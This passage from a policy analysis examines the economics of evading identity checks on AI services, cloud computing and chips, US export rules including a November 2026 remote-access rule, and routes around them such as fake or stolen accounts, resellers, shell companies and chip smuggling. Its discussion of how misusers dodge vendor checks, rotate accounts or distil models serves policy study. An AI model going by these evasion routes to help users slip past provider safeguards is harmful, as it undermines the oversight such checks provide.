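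Faster detection therefore raises the cost of evading an identity check. Halving the use that a borrowed identity yields has the same effect as doubling its price, but a vendor has more control over its own monitoring than over black-market prices. The cost of evasion depends on how much someone can use an account before it closes, not how many days it lasts. A user who expects to lose an account within a week will use it as heavily as possible until then, so a spending limit on new accounts helps even if detection gets no faster. The gap rule still applies. If a reseller offers the same access for an extra 25 cents per dollar, closing accounts twice as fast adds only 10 cents to the user's costs, not 15, because the user can switch to the reseller.

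For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, at a median price of 4 cents. Twitter then shut down nearly all the accounts these sellers had registered, including those still in stock. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterward, 90 percent no longer worked on arrival. The sellers had barely changed their prices, but a working account now effectively cost about 40 cents. Two weeks later, 54 percent of purchased accounts didn't work, which put the effective price at about 9 cents. The purge was very effective, but most of its effect faded within two weeks, and advertised prices did not reflect it.

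Stricter registration can also raise prices, until sellers find a cheaper way to meet the requirement. In *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts*, Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues (2014) studied Google accounts verified by phone. Their slides report that these accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others. Sellers then began using free internet phone numbers, and prices fell by 30 to 40 percent until Google penalized the phone carriers that sellers abused most.

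The price of evasion also varies by country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), text-message verification for a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification. It cost 26 cents in the United States and 8 cents in Russia. Japan's rules add little to the cost of fake accounts on a platform that also accepts Russian numbers, because people can use those instead.

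### Coins, computing, answers and weights compared

The costs of evasion depend on what the user is trying to get:

| | Stolen coins | Rented computing | API output | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the user cash out? | Usually | No | No | No |
| Is there a public trail? | Yes, a permanent ledger | No, only the provider's records | No, only the vendor's logs | No, and often no private record either |
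| Can anyone withdraw it? | Only if an issuer can freeze the coins | Yes, but not the results | Future answers only | No |
| Can the user copy it? | No | Not the computing, but any model trained with it | Yes | Yes, at almost no cost |
| How concentrated is supply? | Little, with many exchanges and brokers | Highly for large jobs, less for small ones | Highly for the strongest models | One developer before release, anyone with a copy after |
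| How much does harm take? | The harm grows with the sum | A great deal to train a strong model, little to run one | A few answers for some crimes, a great many for distillation | One copy and a machine to run it |

Computing is easier to guard than cryptocurrency in one important respect, because it needs scarce hardware and a lot of electricity. Anyone can copy a mixer's code, but few evaders could build a rival supply of computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects from the trend that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will reach $770 billion in 2026.

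Concentrated ownership helps identity checks most when the job is large. Someone who needs a few chips needs only one willing owner among those who hold the other 29 percent, much as a Tornado Cash user needed only one willing block builder. Someone who needs tens of thousands of chips in one place has few sellers to choose from and must keep renting for weeks, so a provider that becomes suspicious on day 20 can still stop the work. Ownership is also more concentrated than use. Epoch AI points out that organizations other than the top AI laboratories use a lot of the world's AI computing, so watching only those laboratories would miss it.

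AI is harder to guard in other respects. Stolen coins are worth less than clean money until somebody agrees to exchange them. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) models this difference mathematically. Ignoring the risk of punishment, laundering a dollar gains the criminal *b* − *d* − *c*, where *b* is the value of a clean dollar to the criminal, *d* is the value of a dirty one and *c* is the cost of laundering it. If a clean dollar is worth $1, a dirty one is worth 60 cents and laundering costs 10 cents, the gain is 30 cents. Stricter rules reduce this gain, so criminals launder less and spend more of the money dirty. This makes crime less profitable, but it may still be profitable.

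With a model's answer, *d* is practically equal to *b*. Code from a model works just as well if the user got it through a fraudulent account, so the user has nothing to launder and doesn't have to pass a second identity check to use it. The same is true of a copied file of model weights. Cryptocurrency investigators get a second chance to catch a user who cashes out, but AI companies get no such chance with a user who needs only one answer. They do get one with a user who needs more answers later.

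AI evaders also avoid a cost that fraudsters can't spread across accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) notes that fixed costs such as software fall per account as an operation grows, but the cost of each cash-out point, such as a bank card or a recruited helper, doesn't. An operation that distils a model needs software and accounts but no cash-out points. But it still has to automate many accounts, and automated accounts tend to behave alike, which helps a vendor find them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that rotating between accounts can itself look unusual.

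A very small amount of AI use may be enough to do harm. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute had models attack simulated company networks. A long run cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. The networks had no active defenders, so a real attack could cost much more. Still, if using a borrowed identity added 15 cents to each dollar spent, the most expensive run would cost only about $13 more. That surcharge won't deter a serious criminal, so the vendor has to detect the misuse and refuse.

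Open-weight models also limit what a check on closed ones can achieve, because a user whom a vendor turns away loses only the difference between its model and the best one available for download. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking ability, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October. The two institutes use different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap is growing. The gap doesn't matter to someone whose task an open-weight model can already do, but a few months may matter a great deal to someone who needs the latest abilities. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

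### Where the model is too simple

The model treats the price of the next route as fixed, but a rush of new customers can push it up. The Cambridge researchers found that fake accounts became 12 percent more expensive on Telegram and 15 percent more expensive on WhatsApp in the weeks before national elections, probably because demand rose. If many evaders switch to a route with limited supply, a check on the old route can raise their costs by more than the original price difference between the two routes. This may happen with rented chips but won't happen with a downloaded file, since one more copy costs almost nothing.

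States fit the model poorly because they can absorb losses that would ruin a private criminal. They also may not need the market. The Cambridge researchers say state operations are hard to see in their data because states often use their own closed infrastructure, although some probably buy from smaller sellers. Low prices for borrowed identities are therefore weak evidence of what a state can do.

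Stolen accounts can make evasion cheaper than honest use, even if the identity check correctly identified the account's owner. Someone who borrows an identity still pays for the use, so in the earlier example each dollar of use costs $1.15. Someone who buys a stolen account for $30 and runs up $200 on the victim's bill pays 15 cents per dollar of use. If the vendor closes the account twice as fast, the buyer still pays only 30 cents.

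Other people hardly respond to price, such as the users who left Tornado Cash rather than break the law. An honest user may give up when faced with a form that a criminal would fill in with false details. Someone bent on revenge may ignore both the expense and the risk. People also act on the risk they perceive, so a well-publicized arrest can deter them even if the actual odds of being caught have not changed.

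### What the model predicts

Identity checks on cloud computing should work better against customers who need many chips in one place for weeks than against those who need a few chips for an afternoon. Evaders with large jobs will probably look for a provider abroad or try to buy the chips themselves, so strict checks at American companies will matter less if either option is cheap. If disguised customers regularly complete very large training runs at big providers, this analysis is wrong that concentrated supply makes evasion harder.

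For APIs, how quickly a vendor closes bad accounts probably matters more than which document it asks for. The premium evaders pay over the official price roughly measures how much the checks cost them. If resellers charge the official price or less, then either the checks cost them very little, they have another source of income, as the Chinese money brokers do, or they use stolen accounts. Vendors will probably also catch large operations more often than small ones, and people who are content with an open-weight model probably won't pay a premium.

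Once one approved user shares a model's weights, avoiding the identity check should take only the effort of finding a copy. Unofficial copies of any popular model should therefore appear soon after its developer begins vetting downloads, and the hardware needed to run the model should be the lasting obstacle. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year, so this obstacle shrinks over time. If a widely wanted set of weights stayed with approved users for a year, that would be evidence against this account.

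## Customer checks at cloud providers

Identity checks ought to work best on large jobs at cloud providers, and American officials have tried to use them there in two ways. They proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers, as banks do, and made the supply of advanced chips depend on who will rent them. The identity proposal stalled, but the chip controls became much stricter in November 2026.

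### Identity rules for cloud companies

President Trump began the effort with Executive Order 13984, issued on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Foreign hackers had often rented American servers through resellers and moved on before investigators could identify them. The order directed the Commerce Department to require identity checks and records, and let the department restrict accounts for particular people or countries with a history of abuse. It covered accounts of any size, since a hacker may need only one cheap server.

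In October 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers check only AI developers who use enough computing to build the most advanced models. Government and industry would set the threshold and adjust it as training methods changed, and providers would report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim also wanted allied governments to join, because a purely American scheme would send customers abroad. The threshold would exempt nearly all customers from the check, but it would also miss anyone who can do harm with less computing.

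Later that month, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on foreigners who train large models on American clouds. The department's January 2024 proposal combined this reporting requirement with the 2021 order. Each provider would have needed a customer identification program that recorded a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and network addresses. It would also have had to verify the customer's identity and identify a company's beneficial owners. A provider can't tell who is foreign without asking, so in practice it would have had to question its American customers too.

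Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have needed their own programs. A provider that learned a reseller was not complying would have had to end the relationship. This would have made American providers responsible for policing businesses that the department could not easily reach.

The training reports were due within 15 days of the provider learning of a run. They covered models that could help with serious hacking. Until the department wrote a technical definition, Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023.

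The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect training reports, but he left his own 2021 order in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule since. American cloud companies check customers for reasons such as preventing fraud and complying with sanctions law, but they still seem to have no general federal duty to verify who rents their machines.

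### Why renting was not an export

Export controls already restricted who could buy advanced chips, but they did not cover most rentals because of how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, had defined an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had concluded that a company providing computing power over the internet exports nothing. The customer receives results, while the machine stays where it is. BIS took a similar view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it.

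A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that it could not buy, though with some limits. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that access to advanced chips for training AI could need a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But a provider had to connect the customer to one of those uses, which is much harder than finding out where the customer's parent company is.

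BIS has been firmer about purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. Some businesses doubted this in 2025, when BIS said it would not enforce a later set of rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the requirement still applied to subsidiaries. Supplying the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore required a licence, although the subsidiary could usually rent them from a local data center without one.

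### Customer checks as a condition of selling to China

While BIS was restricting Chinese companies abroad, it was also allowing more sales to China itself. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' capabilities before export.

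The buyer has to carry out "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that this means vetting the buyer's own customers, particularly for links to foreign militaries. The seller must also give BIS a list of remote users that are located, or have a parent company, in any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

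These conditions make the Chinese company that receives the chips responsible for checking customers. BIS can't easily inspect or fine that company, and Chinese law may conflict with the conditions. BIS has power over the seller and over future licences, so a buyer that wants more chips has a reason to cooperate, but it has less power over the buyer than a bank regulator has over a bank. BIS is in a similar position to a cryptocurrency exchange that must decide whether to trust the checks of an exchange abroad.

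### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress want to close the rental gap by changing the law. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it does exports, with licences and penalties. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows that its sponsor, Mike Lawler, used a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. If the bill became law, BIS would still have to write rules before the law required anyone to check customers.

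The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) announced a Senate version on 17 December 2025. This version seems narrower. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, it would apply when a "foreign person of concern" outside the United States uses a cloud service to reach a controlled item somewhere else. The access would also have to involve one of three dangers: training models that could assist with weapons of mass destruction or hacking, tools built mainly for offensive hacking, or surveillance that undermines human rights.

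IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The text uses a standard definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer controls the operating system and the software. A provider that runs the training software for the customer could argue that it sells a different kind of service.

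Latham & Watkins reports that the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged the Senate's leaders to prioritize it, arguing that BIS could not fully enforce export controls without it. The bill was still pending on 4 December, when *No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), listed it among upcoming legislation. If the two chambers have not passed the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

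### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule before Congress acted. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which took effect on 19 November, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, sends them from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to give a Chinese company a significant volume of computing. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the licence is for the chips. The 2009 opinion therefore still stands in principle, but far fewer providers can now rely on it.

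The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Export law treats a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item never moves. Suppose a data center in Japan buys chips to serve local banks and later rents a large block of them to a Chinese laboratory. The data center's owner or operator may then need a licence, although the original sale was lawful. Morrison Foerster notes that even a company that had no part in that sale may need one.

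The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule treats Hong Kong as part of China. It therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, but may not cover a Singaporean company that is partly owned by Chinese investors if its ultimate parent is headquartered outside these places. Data centers and chip exporters must still look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in these places, because those ties may reveal the real parent.

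**How much computing counts.** A license is required above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add up the computing in data centers that share resources, balance work and copy data between them as a single system. In its introduction, BIS refers to both "an entity" and "companies" that receive the computing, so a cautious operator would add up the computing it provides to all its Chinese customers instead of measuring each customer's separately.

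**What the seller must know.** In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller ignores warning signs or deliberately avoids finding out. This gives sellers a reason to check customers carefully, but a seller who asks sensible questions and receives convincing lies may have broken no rule. "Ways around cloud checks, from shell companies to training over the internet" covers this kind of deception.

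The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. BIS will review applications for everything else case by case.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". A data center needs a steady supply of newer chips, so losing access to them could do more damage than a fine. The loss would matter less to an operator that plans to leave the business or can buy chips through someone else.

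Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

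These examples show how the two licence requirements fit together. They assume that no other restriction applies:

| Chips and customer | Licence needed under the rule? |
|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s in Japan, rented to a Chinese AI company | Yes |
| 500 H100s in Japan, rented to the same company | No, unless other customers or linked sites bring the total above the threshold |
| 2,000 H100s in Japan, rented to a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese parent | Yes |
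| 2,000 H100s in Japan that run a Chinese online shop's recommendations | No |
| A Malaysian company's data center in Malaysia with only local customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company's data center in Malaysia with only local customers | No, but someone must file the reports |
| An American company's data center in Malaysia that rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | Yes, because of the customer |

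The November rule also formally rescinds a much broader plan, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. It also covered the weights of some advanced models ("Identity checks on open-weight models"). Foreign governments and chip companies objected, and BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The US has moved from limiting chip purchases by country to asking who uses the chips, with the five added countries as an exception.

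### Data centers inside the United States

The November rule probably does not cover a data center in Virginia. In one passage, BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", which suggests that the rule does cover it. But elsewhere BIS refers to overseas data centers, and its press release mentions only those in third countries.

The ordinary definitions in export law support the same reading. An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and a transfer takes place within a foreign country. Shipping a chip from a factory in Taiwan to Virginia and keeping it there is none of these. "Wherever located" still has a purpose under this reading, because it extends the rule to data centers in friendly countries such as Japan and Britain.

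If this is right, a Chinese laboratory would need no licence under the November rule to rent a cluster in Virginia, but would need one to rent the same cluster in Japan. American officials can at least subpoena a company in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer, but only if they know which customer to look for. The stalled 2024 proposal was meant to provide that information. The Remote Access Security Act could fill the gap. As PolicyRisk describes the Senate version, it would cover users who are outside the United States and away from the chip, even if the chip is in Virginia.

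### What 12 million TPP can do

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it.

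No cluster runs at full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of full speed, which is a reasonable rate for a large training run, 758 H100s could do this much work in 90 days:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The table compares this rate with some well-known models and legal thresholds. The figures for the two models are estimates.

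| | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model of December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| California's law on frontier models, and Biden's order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10½ years |
| xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

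Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for much of its training, could cut these times by up to half, because the H100 handles them twice as fast. Even so, a customer just below the threshold would take too long to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, and the largest runs have probably grown since. The customer could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open-weight models at its release.

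The threshold is strict for training. It is about a hundredth of the cluster size in Biden's order and less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in most countries import each year without a licence. BIS evidently wanted to stop more than the largest runs. Developers also use computing to run experiments, fine-tune existing models and generate training data, none of which needs a giant cluster.

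The rule also covers running models, so the threshold matters there too. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that its entire public service used about 1,800 chips of similar power on average, and the threshold is about two-fifths of that number. AIAIAI.FYI reports that analysts at SemiAnalysis expect Chinese laboratories to train their models at home and run them abroad. A large service abroad would still need a licence, unless its operator divided it among unlinked data centers.

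A capacity limit also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer can keep 700 H100s for years without a licence, even though their total work would eventually exceed that of a larger cluster that needs a licence to run for a month. The 2024 proposal instead counted the operations in a training run, which is closer to what regulators care about but harder for a provider to measure.

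### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

The November rule requires little technical monitoring. A cloud company can calculate a customer's TPP from billing records and the chip model, without inspecting the customer's stored data.

The provider can also use the bill to calculate the largest training run the customer could have done. At full speed, 758 H100s could perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in 90 days, or twice as many 8-bit operations. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations done entirely at its own site, but the customer could have done part of such a run elsewhere.

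Heim and colleagues suggest that network traffic and power use help distinguish training from other work. In a typical large training run, the chips work in step for weeks and exchange updates at regular intervals, with little outside traffic. A model running for the public receives constant traffic, which rises and falls with the time of day where its users are. A customer with unusual methods could blur the difference. These signals also show only the kind of work, so a model for drug discovery can look much like one for hacking.

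This makes the recommender exception hard to enforce. Many modern recommender systems use the same kind of neural network as language models and run on the same chips. A provider can easily see whether a customer exceeds the size threshold, and it can check that the customer operates an online shop, but it may have to take the customer's word for what it uses a particular block of chips for.

To find out who owns a customer, a cloud provider has to use company registers, bank details, contracts and interviews, the same sources a bank uses to find a beneficial owner. It can't get this information by measuring chips and networks. The provider must find where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and a holding company in a secretive jurisdiction can hide that as effectively as it can hide an individual owner.

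Many data centers also involve several businesses. One company may own the building, a second may own the servers, a third may rent them out as a cloud service, and a fourth may resell that service. The building's owner might see only the electricity bill. The rule covers indirect access and names both owners and operators of data centers, so none of them can assume that another company is responsible for the checks. But it does not give the building's owner access to the reseller's customer list.

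### Objections from the industry

Cloud and chip companies have long argued that strict American rules send customers to foreign competitors. This was a strong argument against the 2024 proposal, which covered only American providers and their resellers, because a foreign customer who disliked the questions could rent the same Nvidia chips from an independent company abroad. The argument is much weaker against the November rule, which applies to the chips no matter who owns the data center. Morrison Foerster notes that operators can't avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made equipment, as they sometimes can when American parts make up only a small share of a product. The rule doesn't cover Chinese-designed chips that fall outside American export law, so the argument will become stronger if those chips improve.

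Companies can also object that they cannot identify every customer's ultimate parent. The "knowledge" standard partly answers this, since it does not punish an honest mistake after a serious inquiry. But companies must still guess how much inquiry is enough. Chip sellers face the threat of severe penalties under a rule that is a few weeks old, without the decades of guidance and examinations that banks can rely on.

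Sellers seem to be responding to this uncertainty by refusing more customers than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, cites a CNBC report that some sellers won't supply specialized AI cloud companies if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. The rule would let a data center rent several hundred H100s to those firms, but sellers can't easily monitor rentals after delivery, so a complete ban is the safer contract condition. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or cancelled in the first two weeks or so after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure doesn't show how much of that business was above the threshold or will return once companies have licences.

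The threshold and the method of adding up linked sites are also in dispute, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese companies from the rest. This would make the total easier to calculate, but it would leave chips idle when only one group of customers is busy. BIS has good reason to count linked sites together, because otherwise a customer could rent 700 chips in each of several buildings and use them as one cluster.

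The industry's best legal objection is that BIS did not give fair notice to operators of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those data centers "contestable". Operators can argue that BIS told companies in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing was not an export, and that they invested on that basis. BIS can point to its 2025 warning, but that concerned military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, not ordinary commercial training. The developers of cryptocurrency mixers made a similar complaint, but data center operators are in a stronger position because they relied on formal opinions and have 90 days to obtain a licence.

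## Ways around cloud checks, from shell companies to training over the internet

Companies that the November rule shuts out of foreign data centers can look for computing elsewhere. They can hide behind another company, buy smuggled chips, spread the work over several suppliers or, at the most decentralized extreme, train on strangers' machines over the internet. Chinese developers have already obtained a great deal of computing abroad or through smugglers, and some of it was lawful when they got it:

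| Arrangement | Before the November 2026 rule | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data center | Generally lawful | The supplier needs a licence above the threshold |
| A reseller rents foreign capacity to a Chinese company | Generally lawful | The same, because the rule covers indirect access |
| A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys advanced chips | The supplier needed a licence, though some companies doubted it | The supplier needs a licence |
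| A front company buys chips and sends them to China | Unlawful without a licence | Unlawful without a licence |

### Subsidiaries and shell companies

For about a year before BIS issued guidance in May 2026, some suppliers acted as if a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy chips that its parent could not. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an industry source who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in that period. This estimate comes from one anonymous person and covers chips delivered outside China, so it can't simply be added to estimates of smuggling into China.

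The guidance confirmed that these sales needed a licence, but it let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using the chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't define the phrase or give a timeline. Some subsidiaries may therefore still be using chips that their suppliers should not have sold them.

A shell company hides who is behind it, whereas a subsidiary usually shares its parent's name or appears in its parent's accounts. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that two men created a fake real-estate company in Tampa to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. According to the prosecutors, 400 A100 chips went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers and one of 50 H200 chips. An American address would satisfy a seller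 that checked only the customer's location, but one that asked why a real-estate company needed 400 AI chips might have stopped the order.

Documented shell companies mostly bought chips, because a Chinese company that wanted to rent them could usually do so in its own name. The November rule gives renters a reason to hide their parent companies too. Cloud providers may therefore see more disguised customers, and their past experience won't show how well they can recognize such customers.

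BIS has also tried to extend its controls to companies that blacklisted firms own. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that rule for a year from 10 November 2025, with a possible extension. During the suspension, a blacklisted company could more easily keep buying through an affiliate that was not itself on the list.

### Resellers of cloud capacity

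Megaspeed International, a Singapore company founded in 2023, shows how hard it can be to tell lawful rental from smuggling. It rents computing in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies, which was generally lawful before the November rule. American authorities suspect it of also sending chips to China illegally.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion and describes a network of beneficial owners who may have ties to China.

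A joint statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) shows how slowly the authorities moved. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and American agents visited its premises with Singapore police. In November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, the Treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. Better identity checks would not have prevented the delay, because the authorities already knew which company to investigate.

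Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed has announced an inventory audit to account for its restricted chips. An audit can show where the chips are, but not who has been using them remotely. To identify those users, investigators would need the company's customer records, and possibly those of customers who resold their share. Such reselling resembles the nested accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges.

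It is unclear how much computing Chinese companies rented this way. After the November rule, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, which suggests that the trade was large. But that figure is the value of contracts over an unspecified period, not the number of chips in use.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of physical smuggling are better, though still rough. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

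Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First, it added up alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations, discounted them for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each probably sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

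The allegations alone come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for about nine-tenths of the itemized total. Supermicro is an American server maker whose cofounder was arrested in March 2026. Prosecutors say he and other employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company that had no capacity to store or use the quantities it ordered. But they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. If either case collapsed, the documented total would fall sharply.

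The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI guesses, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that the authorities and journalists have found about a quarter of it, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. From the same evidence, the estimated number of smuggled chips is eight times as high if they have found 10 percent as it is if they have found 80 percent.

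Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its market estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the three estimates were independent.

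Small deals are easier to document but add little to the total. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, or half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so these figures are minimums. Tom's Hardware reports a larger case in the region, in which prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. Those servers would hold about 7,300 chips if each had the usual eight.

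Chip smuggling is less concentrated than cloud computing. In 2024, journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips in China, where selling them is legal. American authorities can reach the people who divert the chips abroad but not most of the people who resell them. Export controls do make chips more expensive, since smuggled ones can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. The higher price may deter a small company, but a large laboratory would probably pay it if it had no cheaper source.

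Sellers can inspect large customers, as Nvidia did when a broker's $120 million order triggered a mandatory site visit. Epoch AI nonetheless includes that order among the alleged diversions. An inspection shows where the servers are on one day, and their owner can move them afterward. A cloud provider, by contrast, keeps the chips and can check every month whether the customer has changed.

### How Chinese developers are responding

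It is too early to tell whether the November rule will lead Chinese developers to move from rented chips to smuggled ones, and the first reactions are mostly warnings. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies, said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that American AI companies are also restricting access to their models.

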